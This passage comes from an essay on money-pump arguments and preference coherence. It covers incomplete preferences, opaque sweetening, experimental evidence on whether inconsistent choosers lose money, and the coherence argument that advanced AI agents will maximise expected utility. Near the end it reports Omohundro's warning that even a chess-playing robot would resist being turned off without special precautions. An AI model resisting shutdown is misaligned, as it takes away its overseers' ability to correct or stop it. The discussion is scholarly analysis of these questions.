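But she may have picked arbitrarily, and a longer series of choices can show it. Suppose she is offered either and takes the egg, later agrees to swap it for the album, and then refuses to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If her preferences were complete, transitive and unchanged, the first two choices would mean that she valued the egg and the album equally, and she would have accepted the last swap. So even a theorist who looks only at choices can find evidence that her preferences are incomplete, provided he knows that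 she likes dollars and hasn't changed her mind.

Savage saw that indifference is hard to distinguish from incompleteness, and avoided the problem by working with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is automatically complete, because two options cannot each be strictly preferred to the other. But it may not be transitive when some options cannot be ranked. Ann does not prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, or the album to the egg. Transitivity would then imply that she does not prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, which is false.

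*Constructive Decision Theory* mentions some mundane reasons for failing to compare options, such as obscure properties, lack of time and the effort of working out the answer. A defender of completeness can deal with most of these. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. He likens this to a calculator, which can work out sums without having stored the answers. On this view, Ann doesn't violate completeness just because she has never thought about eggs and albums. She violates it if she thinks it through and still cannot rank them. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, holds that completeness is neither compelling as a norm nor plausible as psychology. It develops an account of rational choice without the axiom and applies it to well-known anomalies in people's behaviour.

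### A pump that allows a loss

Suppose Ann owns the egg (A), and a dealer offers her the album (B) in exchange. If she accepts, he then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar, which would leave her with the egg and a dollar less (A⁻). She cannot rank the egg against the album, or the album against A⁻.

She may accept the first offer because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album, and the second because she doesn't prefer the album to A⁻. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for the egg she already owned. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

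The upfront pump against cycles works because the agent prefers the losing choice. Here Ann has no such preference at either step. She could keep the egg at the start, or take the album and stop there, without going against anything she wants. So the dealer can't count on getting her dollar. He may end up with her egg in place of his album, which need not be a good deal for him.

This is a problem for Gustafsson, because his premise of invulnerability condemns only preferences that force an agent to break a requirement of rationality.

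### How Gustafsson makes the loss compulsory

His solution is to argue first that a rational agent with gaps in her preferences must be cautious, and then to exploit that caution.

1. Accepting both of the dealer's offers is irrational, because Ann pays for what she could have kept.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
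3. The second choice can't be the irrational one. By then she no longer has the option of keeping the egg for free, and she doesn't prefer the album to A⁻.
4. So if she accepts both offers, her mistake was to accept the first.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent in fact goes on to do. So accepting the first offer is a mistake even if she then keeps the album.

The third step relies on separability. Gustafsson supports the fourth by asking which choice the agent would regret. At the second offer she gave up only the album, which she doesn't prefer to what she ended with, but at the first she gave up the egg, which she does prefer to it.

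Under a rule of precaution, Ann should not give up an option for a situation in which she might, without irrationality, end up with a soured version of it and could not end up with anything she prefers to it. The rule protects her from the dealer's two offers, since she keeps the egg. But it makes her vulnerable to a longer series, which Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump. The dealer now makes up to four offers, stopping if she accepts one. He first asks for $1 to leave her alone with her egg, then asks for $2, then offers her the album in exchange for the egg, and finally offers her the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar. The table works backwards from the last offer.

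| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Album for the egg and $1 | Album less $1 | Egg | Either |
| Album for the egg | Album | Egg, or album less $1 | Accepts, as a precaution against the album less $1 |
| Pay $2 to be left alone | Egg less $2 | Album, because she would accept the offer of it | Either |
| Pay $1 to be left alone | Egg less $1 | Album, or egg less $2 | Pays, as a precaution against the egg less $2 |

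So she immediately pays a dollar for the egg she already has. As with the upfront pump, Gustafsson can prove this without assuming that she would choose rationally after an irrational choice.

The argument shares most of its premises with the one against cycles. It doesn't need the premise that every preference has a margin, but it adds several others. Ann's gap must survive a small loss on either side, since the dealer takes money off the egg and off the album. Gustafsson assumes that if the gap can survive a loss on one side, it can survive one on the other. The other added premises are the three that led to the rule of precaution, namely that the double swap is irrational, that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, and that later conduct cannot make an earlier choice rational or irrational. Anyone who already accepts the rule doesn't need these three. Francis and Gustafsson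 concede that the money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles. They cite *Money-Pump Arguments* and a newer paper by Gustafsson, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*.

Most readers will hesitate over the rule of precaution. Ann can turn down all four offers and keep her egg without going against any of her preferences. Yet the rule requires her to pay a dollar to guard against later choices that are entirely up to her and that nothing inclines her to make. If the trouble with the third offer is that refusing it might lead her to accept the fourth, she can refuse both.

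### Thornley's policy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has turned this thought into a general policy, in an argument about AI agents that applies equally to people. An agent who has turned down an option never later chooses anything she ranks below it. In the single-souring pump, if Ann swaps the egg for the album, she has turned down the egg. She prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar, so she refuses the second offer and keeps the album. She can follow the policy without treating the album as better than the egg less a dollar, because the policy only determines which of two unranked options she picks.

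A policy that protected her money by making her act against her preferences would be no better than the resolute agent's plan in the upfront pump. Thornley argues that his policy never does this, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- She knows in advance which trades she will be offered.
- She can use backward induction.

His proof considers an agent who can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. She knows what is coming and reasons backwards, so she goes on only if she doesn't prefer X to both Y and Z. Suppose, for contradiction, that she goes on and the policy makes her act against a preference. It would have to forbid Y, because she prefers X to Y, and leave her with Z, although she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, she would then also prefer X to Z. She would therefore prefer X to both Y and Z, which contradicts the condition for going on.

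The same reasoning covers a last choice among any finite number of options. She starts with an option that is not dispreferred to anything she has turned down. If she prefers another available option to it, then by transitivity that option is also not dispreferred to anything she has turned down, so she can move to it. She repeats this until she prefers no other available option to the one she has reached, and takes that one.

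Each assumption is needed. Suppose Ann's strict preferences were not transitive, and she preferred X to Y and Y to Z but had a gap between X and Z. She could reasonably turn down X for a choice between Y and Z, since Z is not dispreferred to X, but the policy would then forbid Y and require her to take Z, which she likes less. Knowledge matters because surprises can make the policy impossible to follow. If she swaps the egg for the album, and the album unexpectedly burns, she may be left to choose between the egg less a dollar and nothing, both of which she disprefers to the egg she turned down. Thornley answers that such a loss comes from her ignorance and doesn't discredit her preferences. That is a fair answer to the money pump, but anyone who wanted to follow the policy would need a further rule for surprises.

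The policy as stated also leaves a small gap in the four-offer pump. When the dealer first asks for a dollar, Ann has not yet turned anything down. If she is sure that she would later swap the egg for the album, she is in effect choosing between the egg less a dollar and the album. She prefers neither, so she may pay, but she doesn't have to. The loss is therefore permitted again, but not forced. She can rule it out by considering every outcome she could reach, choosing one to which she prefers none of the others, and acting to reach it. She won't want to change course along the way, because she prefers no other reachable outcome to the one she chose.

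Petersen reaches a similar conclusion more formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a set of theorems from 2023. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, had argued that preferential gaps lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies, but Petersen claims this is false.

Gustafsson anticipates a version of the defence in which the agent is certain that she will follow some rule for breaking deadlocks, and that the rule favours the album over the soured egg. Taking the album then seems harmless. He replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what she expects, so her certainty doesn't affect it. To block the argument, she would have to say that breaking her rule later would be irrational, which denies separability because the free egg is a sunk cost once she holds the album.

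He is right that the policy makes her choice depend on the past. But separability is much easier to give up here than with cyclic preferences, because the resolute candidate has to refuse a contract she prefers, while Ann has no preference to go against. She has to choose somehow, and it is hard to see why considering what she gave up would be worse than tossing a coin. Gustafsson could grant that she will never lose a cent and still maintain that her first swap was irrational because it would have been permissible to go on and lose one, but his objection would then not depend on her actually losing money.

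### Has she completed her preferences after all?

One might suspect that the policy only hides the fact that Ann has made up her mind. Once she has swapped the egg for the album, she will always refuse the egg minus a dollar, just as she would if she preferred the album to it. If following the policy amounts to having complete preferences, then the money pump argument has succeeded, just as it does when someone with cyclic preferences escapes the pump by giving up the cycle.

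It doesn't amount to that straight away. The policy permits the three choices that exposed her gap: taking the egg, swapping it for the album, and refusing to swap back for the egg and a dollar. No agent who likes dollars and has complete and transitive preferences would make all three choices, so an observer could still find the gap.

The suspicion is better founded in the long run. Ann won't accept anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down, so having refused the egg and a dollar, she will also refuse the egg alone. She will behave like an agent with complete preferences once she has turned down, for every pair she can't rank, something she prefers to one of the two. Someone who has thousands of such pairs and receives few offers may never reach that point.

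A good deal depends on how long her memory lasts. Suppose she applies the policy only within a single series of offers. On Monday she takes an egg over an album and a dollar. On Tuesday, in an unrelated deal, she takes an album over an egg and a dollar. A utility function that fitted both choices would need

u(egg) ≥ u(album + $1) > u(album) ≥ u(egg + $1) > u(egg),

which makes u(egg) greater than itself. If she carries Monday's refusal over to Tuesday, she can't take the plain album on Tuesday, and this evidence of her gap disappears.

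A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* complained that Petersen's rule moves all the narrowing of the agent's choices to the start instead of preventing it. The complaint also applies to choosing a target in advance. If Ann could see every offer of her life at once, she would settle on one outcome at the beginning, and from then on nobody could tell her from an agent who had ranked that outcome first. The only sign of the gaps in her ranking would be that a slightly better version of some other outcome would not have changed her mind.

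A critic can also accept that the policy works and ask what the agent gains from it. Any agent who avoids losses by following such a rule has a counterpart with complete preferences who avoids them without a rule and may be simpler. That is a reason to expect complete preferences where simplicity matters. But an agent with incomplete preferences can still do as well by her own standards, which the money pump argument was meant to rule out.

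### Opaque sweetening

So far every outcome has been certain. Gambles create a different puzzle for anyone with gaps in their preferences, and it is unrelated to exploitation. The philosopher Caspar Hare discussed it in 2010. Ann, who can't rank law and poetry, chooses between two gambles, each of which uses a coin toss to decide her career. The raise is the same small one as before, which did not enable her to rank the two careers.

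| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Law | Poetry |
| Sweetened gamble | Poetry with a raise | Law with a raise |

The sweetened gamble seems clearly better, because both gambles give her an even chance of each career and the sweetened one adds a raise whichever career she gets. The principle behind this judgment is stochastic dominance, which requires her to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, the first gives her at least as high a chance of something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance.

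But if the coin lands heads, the plain gamble gives her law and the sweetened one gives her poetry with a raise, and she prefers neither. If it lands tails, the plain gamble gives her poetry and the sweetened one gives her law with a raise, and again she prefers neither. She can be certain before the toss that she won't prefer the result of the sweetened gamble, which suggests that she need not prefer the gamble itself. Statewise maximality is the principle that she may lack a preference for one gamble over another if, in every state, she may lack a preference for what the first gives her over what the second gives her.

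Francis and Gustafsson side with stochastic dominance. They first argue against the idea that Ann may always adopt the attitudes she would have if she knew how the coin had landed. Suppose one ticket gives her law with a raise on heads and law without a raise on tails, and another ticket does the reverse. Once she knows how the coin landed, she won't be indifferent between the tickets. But she should be indifferent now, so she can't copy every attitude of her better-informed self. Defenders of statewise maximality would have to explain why she may copy a lack of preference in particular.

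Another argument for statewise maximality is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they lead to. One way to apply this idea is to count a state in favour of a gamble if the agent prefers its outcome in that state, and to ignore states in which she prefers neither outcome. But this rule produces cyclic preferences again, for example among three gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
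|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Law with a raise | Poetry | Law |
| G₂ | Law | Law with a raise | Poetry |
| G₃ | Poetry | Law | Law with a raise |

G₁ is better than G₂ in the first state, and in each of the other two, one gamble gives law, with or without a raise, and the other gives poetry. If she ignored the states in which she has a gap, she would therefore prefer G₁ to G₂. Likewise, she would prefer G₂ to G₃ because of the second state, and G₃ to G₁ because of the third. These preferences form a cycle, so she cannot ignore a state in which she has a gap.

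Francis and Gustafsson think she should look instead at what makes the outcomes attractive. In the original puzzle, the sweetened gamble offers more fulfilment on heads and less on tails, by the same amount, so fulfilment cancels out. It offers less pay on heads and more on tails, and the gain is larger than the loss, so the things she cares about together support the sweetened gamble. On Ann's scores, the plain gamble averages 5.0 whether pay counts for 60% or 40%, while the sweetened one averages 5.6 at 60% and 5.4 at 40%.

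Francis and Gustafsson also offer a direct argument that assumes transitivity and Savage's sure-thing principle. Its crucial step is the claim that Ann should not care which side of the coin brings law and which brings poetry. Statewise maximality casts doubt on this only because she can't rank the two careers. So they add a third outcome that is worse than both in every way. In their example, which uses an apple and an orange, this outcome is poison, and here it can be a dull, unpaid job. Nobody disputes that she should be indifferent between law on heads with the dull job on tails and the reverse, or that the same holds for poetry and the dull job. They then consider three equally likely states.

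| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Law | Poetry | Dull job |
| G₂ | Dull job | Poetry | Law |
| G₃ | Poetry | Dull job | Law |
| G₄ | Poetry | Law | Dull job |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the dull job swaps places with one of the careers. She is indifferent to each swap, so by transitivity she is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. Those two have the same outcome in the third state, so the sure-thing principle allows her to ignore it. In the first two states, one gamble gives law and then poetry, and the other gives poetry and then law. So she is indifferent to which state brings which career. She can therefore replace the plain gamble with one that gives poetry on heads and law on tails, and the sweetened gamble has a better outcome than that one whether the coin lands heads or tails.

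The argument is strong against anyone who accepts its two principles, but the people most likely to tolerate gaps may not accept them. Francis and Gustafsson admit that transitivity may be less compelling for agents with gaps, and those who defend Allais's preferences already reject the sure-thing principle. Nor will a dealer be able to exploit an agent who sides with statewise maximality, because however the coin lands, she doesn't prefer the alternative to the career she gets.

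Lederman proves a further conflict, between independence and a principle called negative dominance, which arises when an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Negative dominance is the seemingly almost trivial principle that an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers at least one outcome of the first to at least one outcome of the second.

Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance, and their counterexample is persuasive. A new employee can choose between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. If each dollar and each day counts the same to her as the last, the certain package beats the gamble on both money and holiday, and it seems reasonable to prefer it. But she may be unable to rank the certain package against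 either of the gamble's possible outcomes, and then she violates negative dominance. An expected-utility maximiser never faces this conflict, because a gamble's expected utility always lies between those of its best and worst outcomes. Someone unwilling to give up negative dominance therefore has to give up either independence or the rich incompleteness that Lederman describes. She could take this as a reason to doubt that such gaps are rational, and that reason doesn't depend on a money pump.

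## Whether inconsistent choosers lose out in practice

Money-pump arguments require only that someone could exploit an inconsistent chooser, not that anyone does. People who repeat these arguments often also believe that inconsistent people do worse than consistent ones in practice, and that their losses teach them to be consistent. Proofs about possible trades cannot establish either claim, and anyone who predicts that human or artificial agents will become more consistent with experience needs evidence for both.

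### Judging choices by their results

In 1996, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence, how well judgments fit together, from correspondence, how well they fit the world. According to Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, Hammond held that a researcher's verdict on people's competence depends on which standard the researcher uses. The predictive criterion is a correspondence standard that measures success by satisfaction. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues use broader measures, such as health, wealth, accuracy and survival. They call a way of choosing ecologically rational if it suits the environment where a person uses it.

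In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig show how far coherence and accuracy can diverge. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, has coherent beliefs. If another person is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it does not, her beliefs are incoherent because they add up to 100.9%, and a bookmaker could exploit her. But if she had HIV, she would take the drugs that could save her life. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a view like the first person's, which by one estimate led to about 330,000 deaths.

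A simple rule can also be inconsistent yet fairly accurate. Suppose Ann wants the used car that will run longest. If two cars' mileages differ by more than 20,000 km, she picks the one with fewer kilometres. Otherwise she picks the newer one.

| Car | Distance driven | Age | Years it will still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 km | 9 years | 4 |
| B | 75,000 km | 6 years | 5 |
| C | 90,000 km | 3 years | 7 |

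Suppose Ann is comparing three used cars. She prefers B to A and C to B because they are newer, but A to C because of its mileage. These preferences form a cycle, so at least one must be wrong, but suppose the other two are right. A buyer who looked only at mileage would have a transitive ranking but be wrong about every pair. Ann could avoid cycles by adding up weighted scores for age and mileage, but she would have to estimate the weights, and a few past cars are a poor basis for that. Arkes and colleagues report that rules which check one feature at a time often predict better than weighted sums when data are scarce.

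Such rules also often agree with weighted sums. If three yes-or-no features have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two together, so checking the features in order gives the same answer as adding up the scores. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 environments in which this condition, or one of two others with the same effect, held in 90% to 97% of comparisons. This is better evidence for simple rules than for inconsistency, because in those comparisons the simple rule makes the same choice as a transitive rule.

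An example from biology seems to show that cyclic preferences can be useful. Houston, McNamara and Steer modelled an animal in winter that burns one unit of energy per period, starves at zero and can store at most 40 units. It can feed in three patches. Patch A gives it a 50% chance of finding two units and has no predators. Patches B and C offer chances of 55% and 75%, each with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. With reserves between 15 and 38, the animal survives best if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Arkes and colleagues conclude that an animal with transitive preferences would be at a disadvantage.

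But the cycle may depend on an incomplete description of the options. If the animal will face the same pair of patches again, it can wait in the safe patch when C is available, because C would quickly restore its reserves later. Waiting is riskier when the only alternative is B. "A, with C to fall back on" and "A, with B to fall back on" are then different options, with different chances of survival. The animal always picks the option with the best chance of survival, and chances of survival are transitive. The example supports Sen's view that choices alone cannot reveal an inconsistency, but it doesn't show that incoherent preferences are an advantage.

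### A search for the costs

Arkes and colleagues went through the research literature for evidence that breaking consistency requirements costs people anything.

| Requirement | What they searched | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 107 articles | No case of anyone continually exploiting a person with intransitive preferences |
| Different methods of asking for a preference should give the same answer | 1,036 articles | Four experiments, in which inconsistencies or their costs soon fell |
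| Invariance | 11 articles, the relevant studies in a 1998 review of framing, and 237 articles that cited it | Only indirect evidence, from negotiation exercises that could affect students' grades |
| Adding a third option should not reverse a preference between two others | 200 publications | None |

In 2011, Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents proposed ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. Participants in that study placed imaginary bets as if two things were more likely to both be true than one of them was to be true. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with real payoffs.

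The review shows that many researchers had assumed inconsistency does harm without testing for it. As Arkes and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that inconsistency is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may have looked for it, found nothing and struggled to publish the result. The search on transitivity also looked for people who had been exploited continually, though the philosophers' argument requires only one payment.

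Some direct evidence suggests that more consistent people do not always do better. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer, and checked whether their probability estimates were consistent with one another and matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The study covered only one medical question and an unusually educated group. In another experiment, with more than 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those who did not. Earnings are an imperfect measure of success, because a person may reasonably accept less money to get it sooner or with more certainty. The researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk, which partly answers this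 objection.

Consistency has costs too. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. Checking every pair of her 3,000 beliefs would require

3,000 × 2,999 ÷ 2 = 4,498,500

comparisons. At one second each, these would fill about 156 eight-hour days. (Arkes and colleagues give a figure of over six years, which appears to be a slip.) Even then she could miss a cycle, since it takes three preferences to make one and no two of them need conflict. Philosophers have answered this kind of objection by extending the Dutch book argument to agents with limited abilities, who would have to be only approximately coherent.

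### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

The best evidence that inconsistent people do worse comes from a different kind of study, which Arkes and colleagues do not discuss. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured how consistently 1,182 adults chose in an experiment and compared the results with their households' wealth. The adults came from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

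In each of 25 rounds, Choi and colleagues showed participants a budget line on a screen. Participants chose a position on the line, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The prices of blue and red points changed from round to round. Only one account would pay, and each was equally likely to be chosen. At the end, the computer picked one round to pay out, at €0.25 a point.

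Two budget lines are enough to show how the consistency index works. Suppose Ann has 100 to spend on each.

| | Price of a blue point | Price of a red point | Ann's choice | What her choice on the other line would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 blue, 40 red | 40 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 80 |
| Line 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 blue, 20 red | 20 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 80 |

On line 1, she could have had 40 blue and 20 red with money left over, so her choice implies that she prefers 20 blue and 40 red. Her choice on line 2 implies the opposite. If she always wants more points, no utility function fits both choices.

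The index is the largest fraction to which all the budgets can shrink without leaving such a contradiction. With a budget of 80, Ann could only just have afforded the allocation she turned down each time, so neither choice would reveal a strict preference. Her index is therefore 0.80. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and anyone's shortfall from 1 is an upper limit on the share of the budget they waste. Ann does waste some of her budget on line 1, where her choice gives her an even chance of 20 or 40 points. For the same money, she could have bought 60 blue points and 20 red, for an even chance of 20 or 60.

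In the 2011 version of the study, Choi and colleagues reported an average score of 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated participants who chose at random. About 23% of the real participants were perfectly consistent. People with higher incomes and more education scored higher. The average was 0.920 among those under 35 and 0.843 among those 65 and over.

In their main result, Choi and colleagues adjusted for income, education, occupation and family structure, and found that household wealth was 15% to 19% higher when the person primarily responsible for the finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency. Further adjustments for past income, risk tolerance and conscientiousness made little difference.

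This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer. Choi and colleagues interpret the index as a sign of a general ability to make decisions. Someone who is careful and good with numbers will probably choose more consistently on the screen and also save more sensibly. Training her to score higher on the budget lines might do nothing for her savings. Wealth could also make people more consistent, if managing more money gives them more practice at budgeting. In the 2011 version, people with higher scores were more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax rules favour, and this may be one way that better decisions lead to wealth. Nobody traded against the participants, so these results don't involve a money pump.

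The index also measures less than full coherence. It tests only whether choices fit some complete and transitive ranking, so a person who violates independence, as Allais's choosers do, could still score 1. Someone who put every point in the blue account, even when red points were cheaper and had the same chance of paying, could also score 1. To test for such patterns, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror images, with blue and red swapped. The average score fell to 0.733.

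### Trading against people

Some experimenters have tried to profit from people's inconsistencies. Most used preference reversals, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied with pairs of gambles such as these:

- The likely bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Consider two bets that each pay about $3.85 on average, one likely to win a small prize and the other a long shot at a larger one. Many people would rather play the likely bet, yet set a higher price on the long shot. Suppose Ann does this, pricing the likely bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader sells her the long shot for $5, swaps it for the likely bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for $3. She now has no bet and is $2 poorer, the difference between her two prices. Each further cycle costs her another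 $2.

*The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) describes experiments in which participants with inconsistent answers had to make losing trades. According to Arkes and colleagues, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit on trades. In a 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds and dropped below 5% after the ninth. In a 2007 experiment by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 participants still had reversals after three rounds. In a 1985 experiment, the average cost of each reversal fell by 39%, but reversals, which were already uncommon, did not become rarer.

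People can lose money by choosing inconsistently, and they quickly learn to stop. They also choose more consistently in new problems, including imaginary ones where the prize is an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. But losing money may not be what changed their behavior. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, note that Cherry and Shogren got the same effects by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anything from anyone.

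Ann could remove the inconsistency by lowering her price for the long shot, raising her price for the likely bet, or changing her choice between them. Participants in the experiments mainly lowered their price for the long shot. That protects them from the trader, but it doesn't show that the lower price is closer to what the bet is worth to them.

### Incentives, learning and markets

Economists often grant that people make inconsistent choices in questionnaires, but argue that high stakes, experience and competition remove the inconsistencies that matter. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman answered that each works only under certain conditions, and that anyone who relies on them must show that those conditions hold.

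Incentives make people pay attention and think longer, which can correct careless mistakes. They help less when an intuition is wrong, just as a cash prize doesn't make a visual illusion disappear unless the viewer can also measure the lines. Most people still chose the dominated pair of gambles when Tversky and Kahneman used real money, although the stakes were small.

Learning requires accurate and immediate feedback about which response suits which situation. Tversky and Kahneman give four reasons why managers, entrepreneurs and politicians often fail to learn from experience. All four apply if, for example, Ann becomes a lawyer instead of a poet. It may be years before she knows how it has turned out, and by then she can't easily trace the result to her decision. Luck will also have affected the result. She never finds out what her life as a poet would have been like, and she won't face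 the same choice again.

Participants in the arbitrage experiments got the feedback that Ann lacks. They lost money within minutes, could see why, and then faced the same kind of choice again. Loomes and colleagues point out that such open money pumping is rare outside confidence tricks, and that people probably avoid those by ignoring strangers' offers rather than by making their preferences consistent.

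They therefore tested whether ordinary trading has the same effect. In a market, only some mistakes leave a trader worse off. If a lottery is worth £3 to Ann and she bids £5 for it, she overpays only if the price falls between £3 and £5. At £6 she doesn't buy, and at £2 she pays less than the lottery is worth to her. In their experiment, 175 students traded a likely bet (an 81% chance of £4) and a long shot (a 19% chance of £18) in six rounds of auctions and later chose between the two, and nobody exploited the students' preference reversals.

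| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: the opposite reversal | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: the opposite reversal | 10 | 12 |

Reversals were slightly more common at the end than at the start. Another inconsistency, the gap between the students' selling and buying prices for each bet, did shrink. An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether had found that reversals declined over five auctions. Loomes and colleagues suspect that those participants were partly copying the market price. In Cox and Grether's type of auction, that price comes from near the bottom of the sellers' range, so copying it would lower the high prices people set on long shots. Long experience doesn't always remove inconsistencies either, as the economist John List found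 violations of dominance among professional dealers in sports cards.

Competition can correct prices even when individuals don't learn, because traders profit by betting against common mistakes. But Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of racetracks where this had only partly happened, although the stakes were high and the bettors were experienced. The odds on which horse would win were accurate, but bettors underestimated the chance that the favourite would come second or third by enough for someone to profit by betting that it would. Other errors give traders nothing to exploit. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen described errors of this kind, such as reacting slowly to economic change, which cost each person too little to notice but have large effects on the economy when many people make them.

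## The coherence argument about advanced AI agents

Many agents that choose inconsistently never lose anything as a result, and some that do never find out. An advanced AI system might be different, because it could search for its own inconsistencies and remove them before they caused any loss. Several writers have inferred that such systems will behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Their coherence argument relies on money pumps, as Gustafsson's does, but its conclusion is a prediction about machines rather than a requirement of rationality.

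### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on self-improving AI, argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) that systems able to improve themselves would converge on the kind of agent found in von Neumann's economic theory. Von Neumann and Savage had started from axioms, but in a talk that year, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), Omohundro said he saw little reason to expect an AI system that had developed in some complicated way to obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it more convincing to argue that a system would be worse off if it broke them.

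An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources even if nobody exploits it. Whatever an agent wants to do, it needs space, time, matter and energy. Omohundro uses "vulnerability" for anything that uses these up with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. His example is an agent who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so keeps driving in a circle between them. Nobody profits from this agent as the dean profits from the candidate.

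Omohundro illustrated the difference between evolution and self-improvement with a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring and the habit would have died out. But evolution makes animals rational only in situations that actually arise. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would consider all possible situations in advance and would have an incentive to remove any vulnerability it found.

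Omohundro applied the coherence argument to choices with known outcomes, to bets with known odds, as in roulette, and to bets that depend on the agent's own estimates, as in horse racing. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) states the conclusion without qualification: any agent must behave as if maximising expected utility, and update its beliefs by Bayes's rule, or it will be open to exploitation. Omohundro considered this important for safety and warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions (Omohundro 2008).

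### Alice's fruit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He begins by asking why an AI should care which theory of choice is popular in textbooks, and answers that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit expected utility theory must be giving up something it wants. In his main example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

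| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards | What an orange must be worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | At least 4 apples |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | At most 2 apples |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | At most 3 apples |

No exchange rate between apples and oranges fits all three trades, and Alice has lost three apples. If apples have any value to her, she would have done better to refuse every trade. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if no set of relative values makes sense of an agent's trades, some other way of trading would have left it with more. When such values do exist, we can express them all in a common unit, called utility.

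The general claim needs a condition, as Alice's trades show. Suppose she knows about all three offers in advance. Some combinations of trades, including the one she chose, are dominated, meaning that another combination would give her more of one fruit without giving her less of the other. Four are not dominated. They leave her with 11 apples, with 8 apples and 1 orange, with 3 apples and 2 oranges, or with 3 oranges. If she takes the first and third trades, she ends up with 3 apples and 2 oranges. This is better than 3 oranges only if an orange is worth less than 3 apples, and better than 8 apples and 1 orange only if an orange is worth more than 5 apples. No exchange rate meets both requirements, even though the combination she took is not dominated.

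Alice could do better if she could split the first trade, since giving 4 apples for 1 orange would leave her with 4 apples and 2 oranges. So the claim holds if trades are small or divisible, and Yudkowsky attaches a similar condition to another example. The exception is less serious for utility functions than for exchange rates, because Alice may like variety, and a utility function that scores whole baskets of fruit could represent that.

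The other example is a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million who cares only about how many lives he saves. He can pay $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves 29 fewer lives than he could have for the same money. To save as many lives as possible, he must accept the options below some price per life and refuse those above it, even if he never thinks of a price. Yudkowsky notes that a single very large option can be an exception, because it may not fit the budget.

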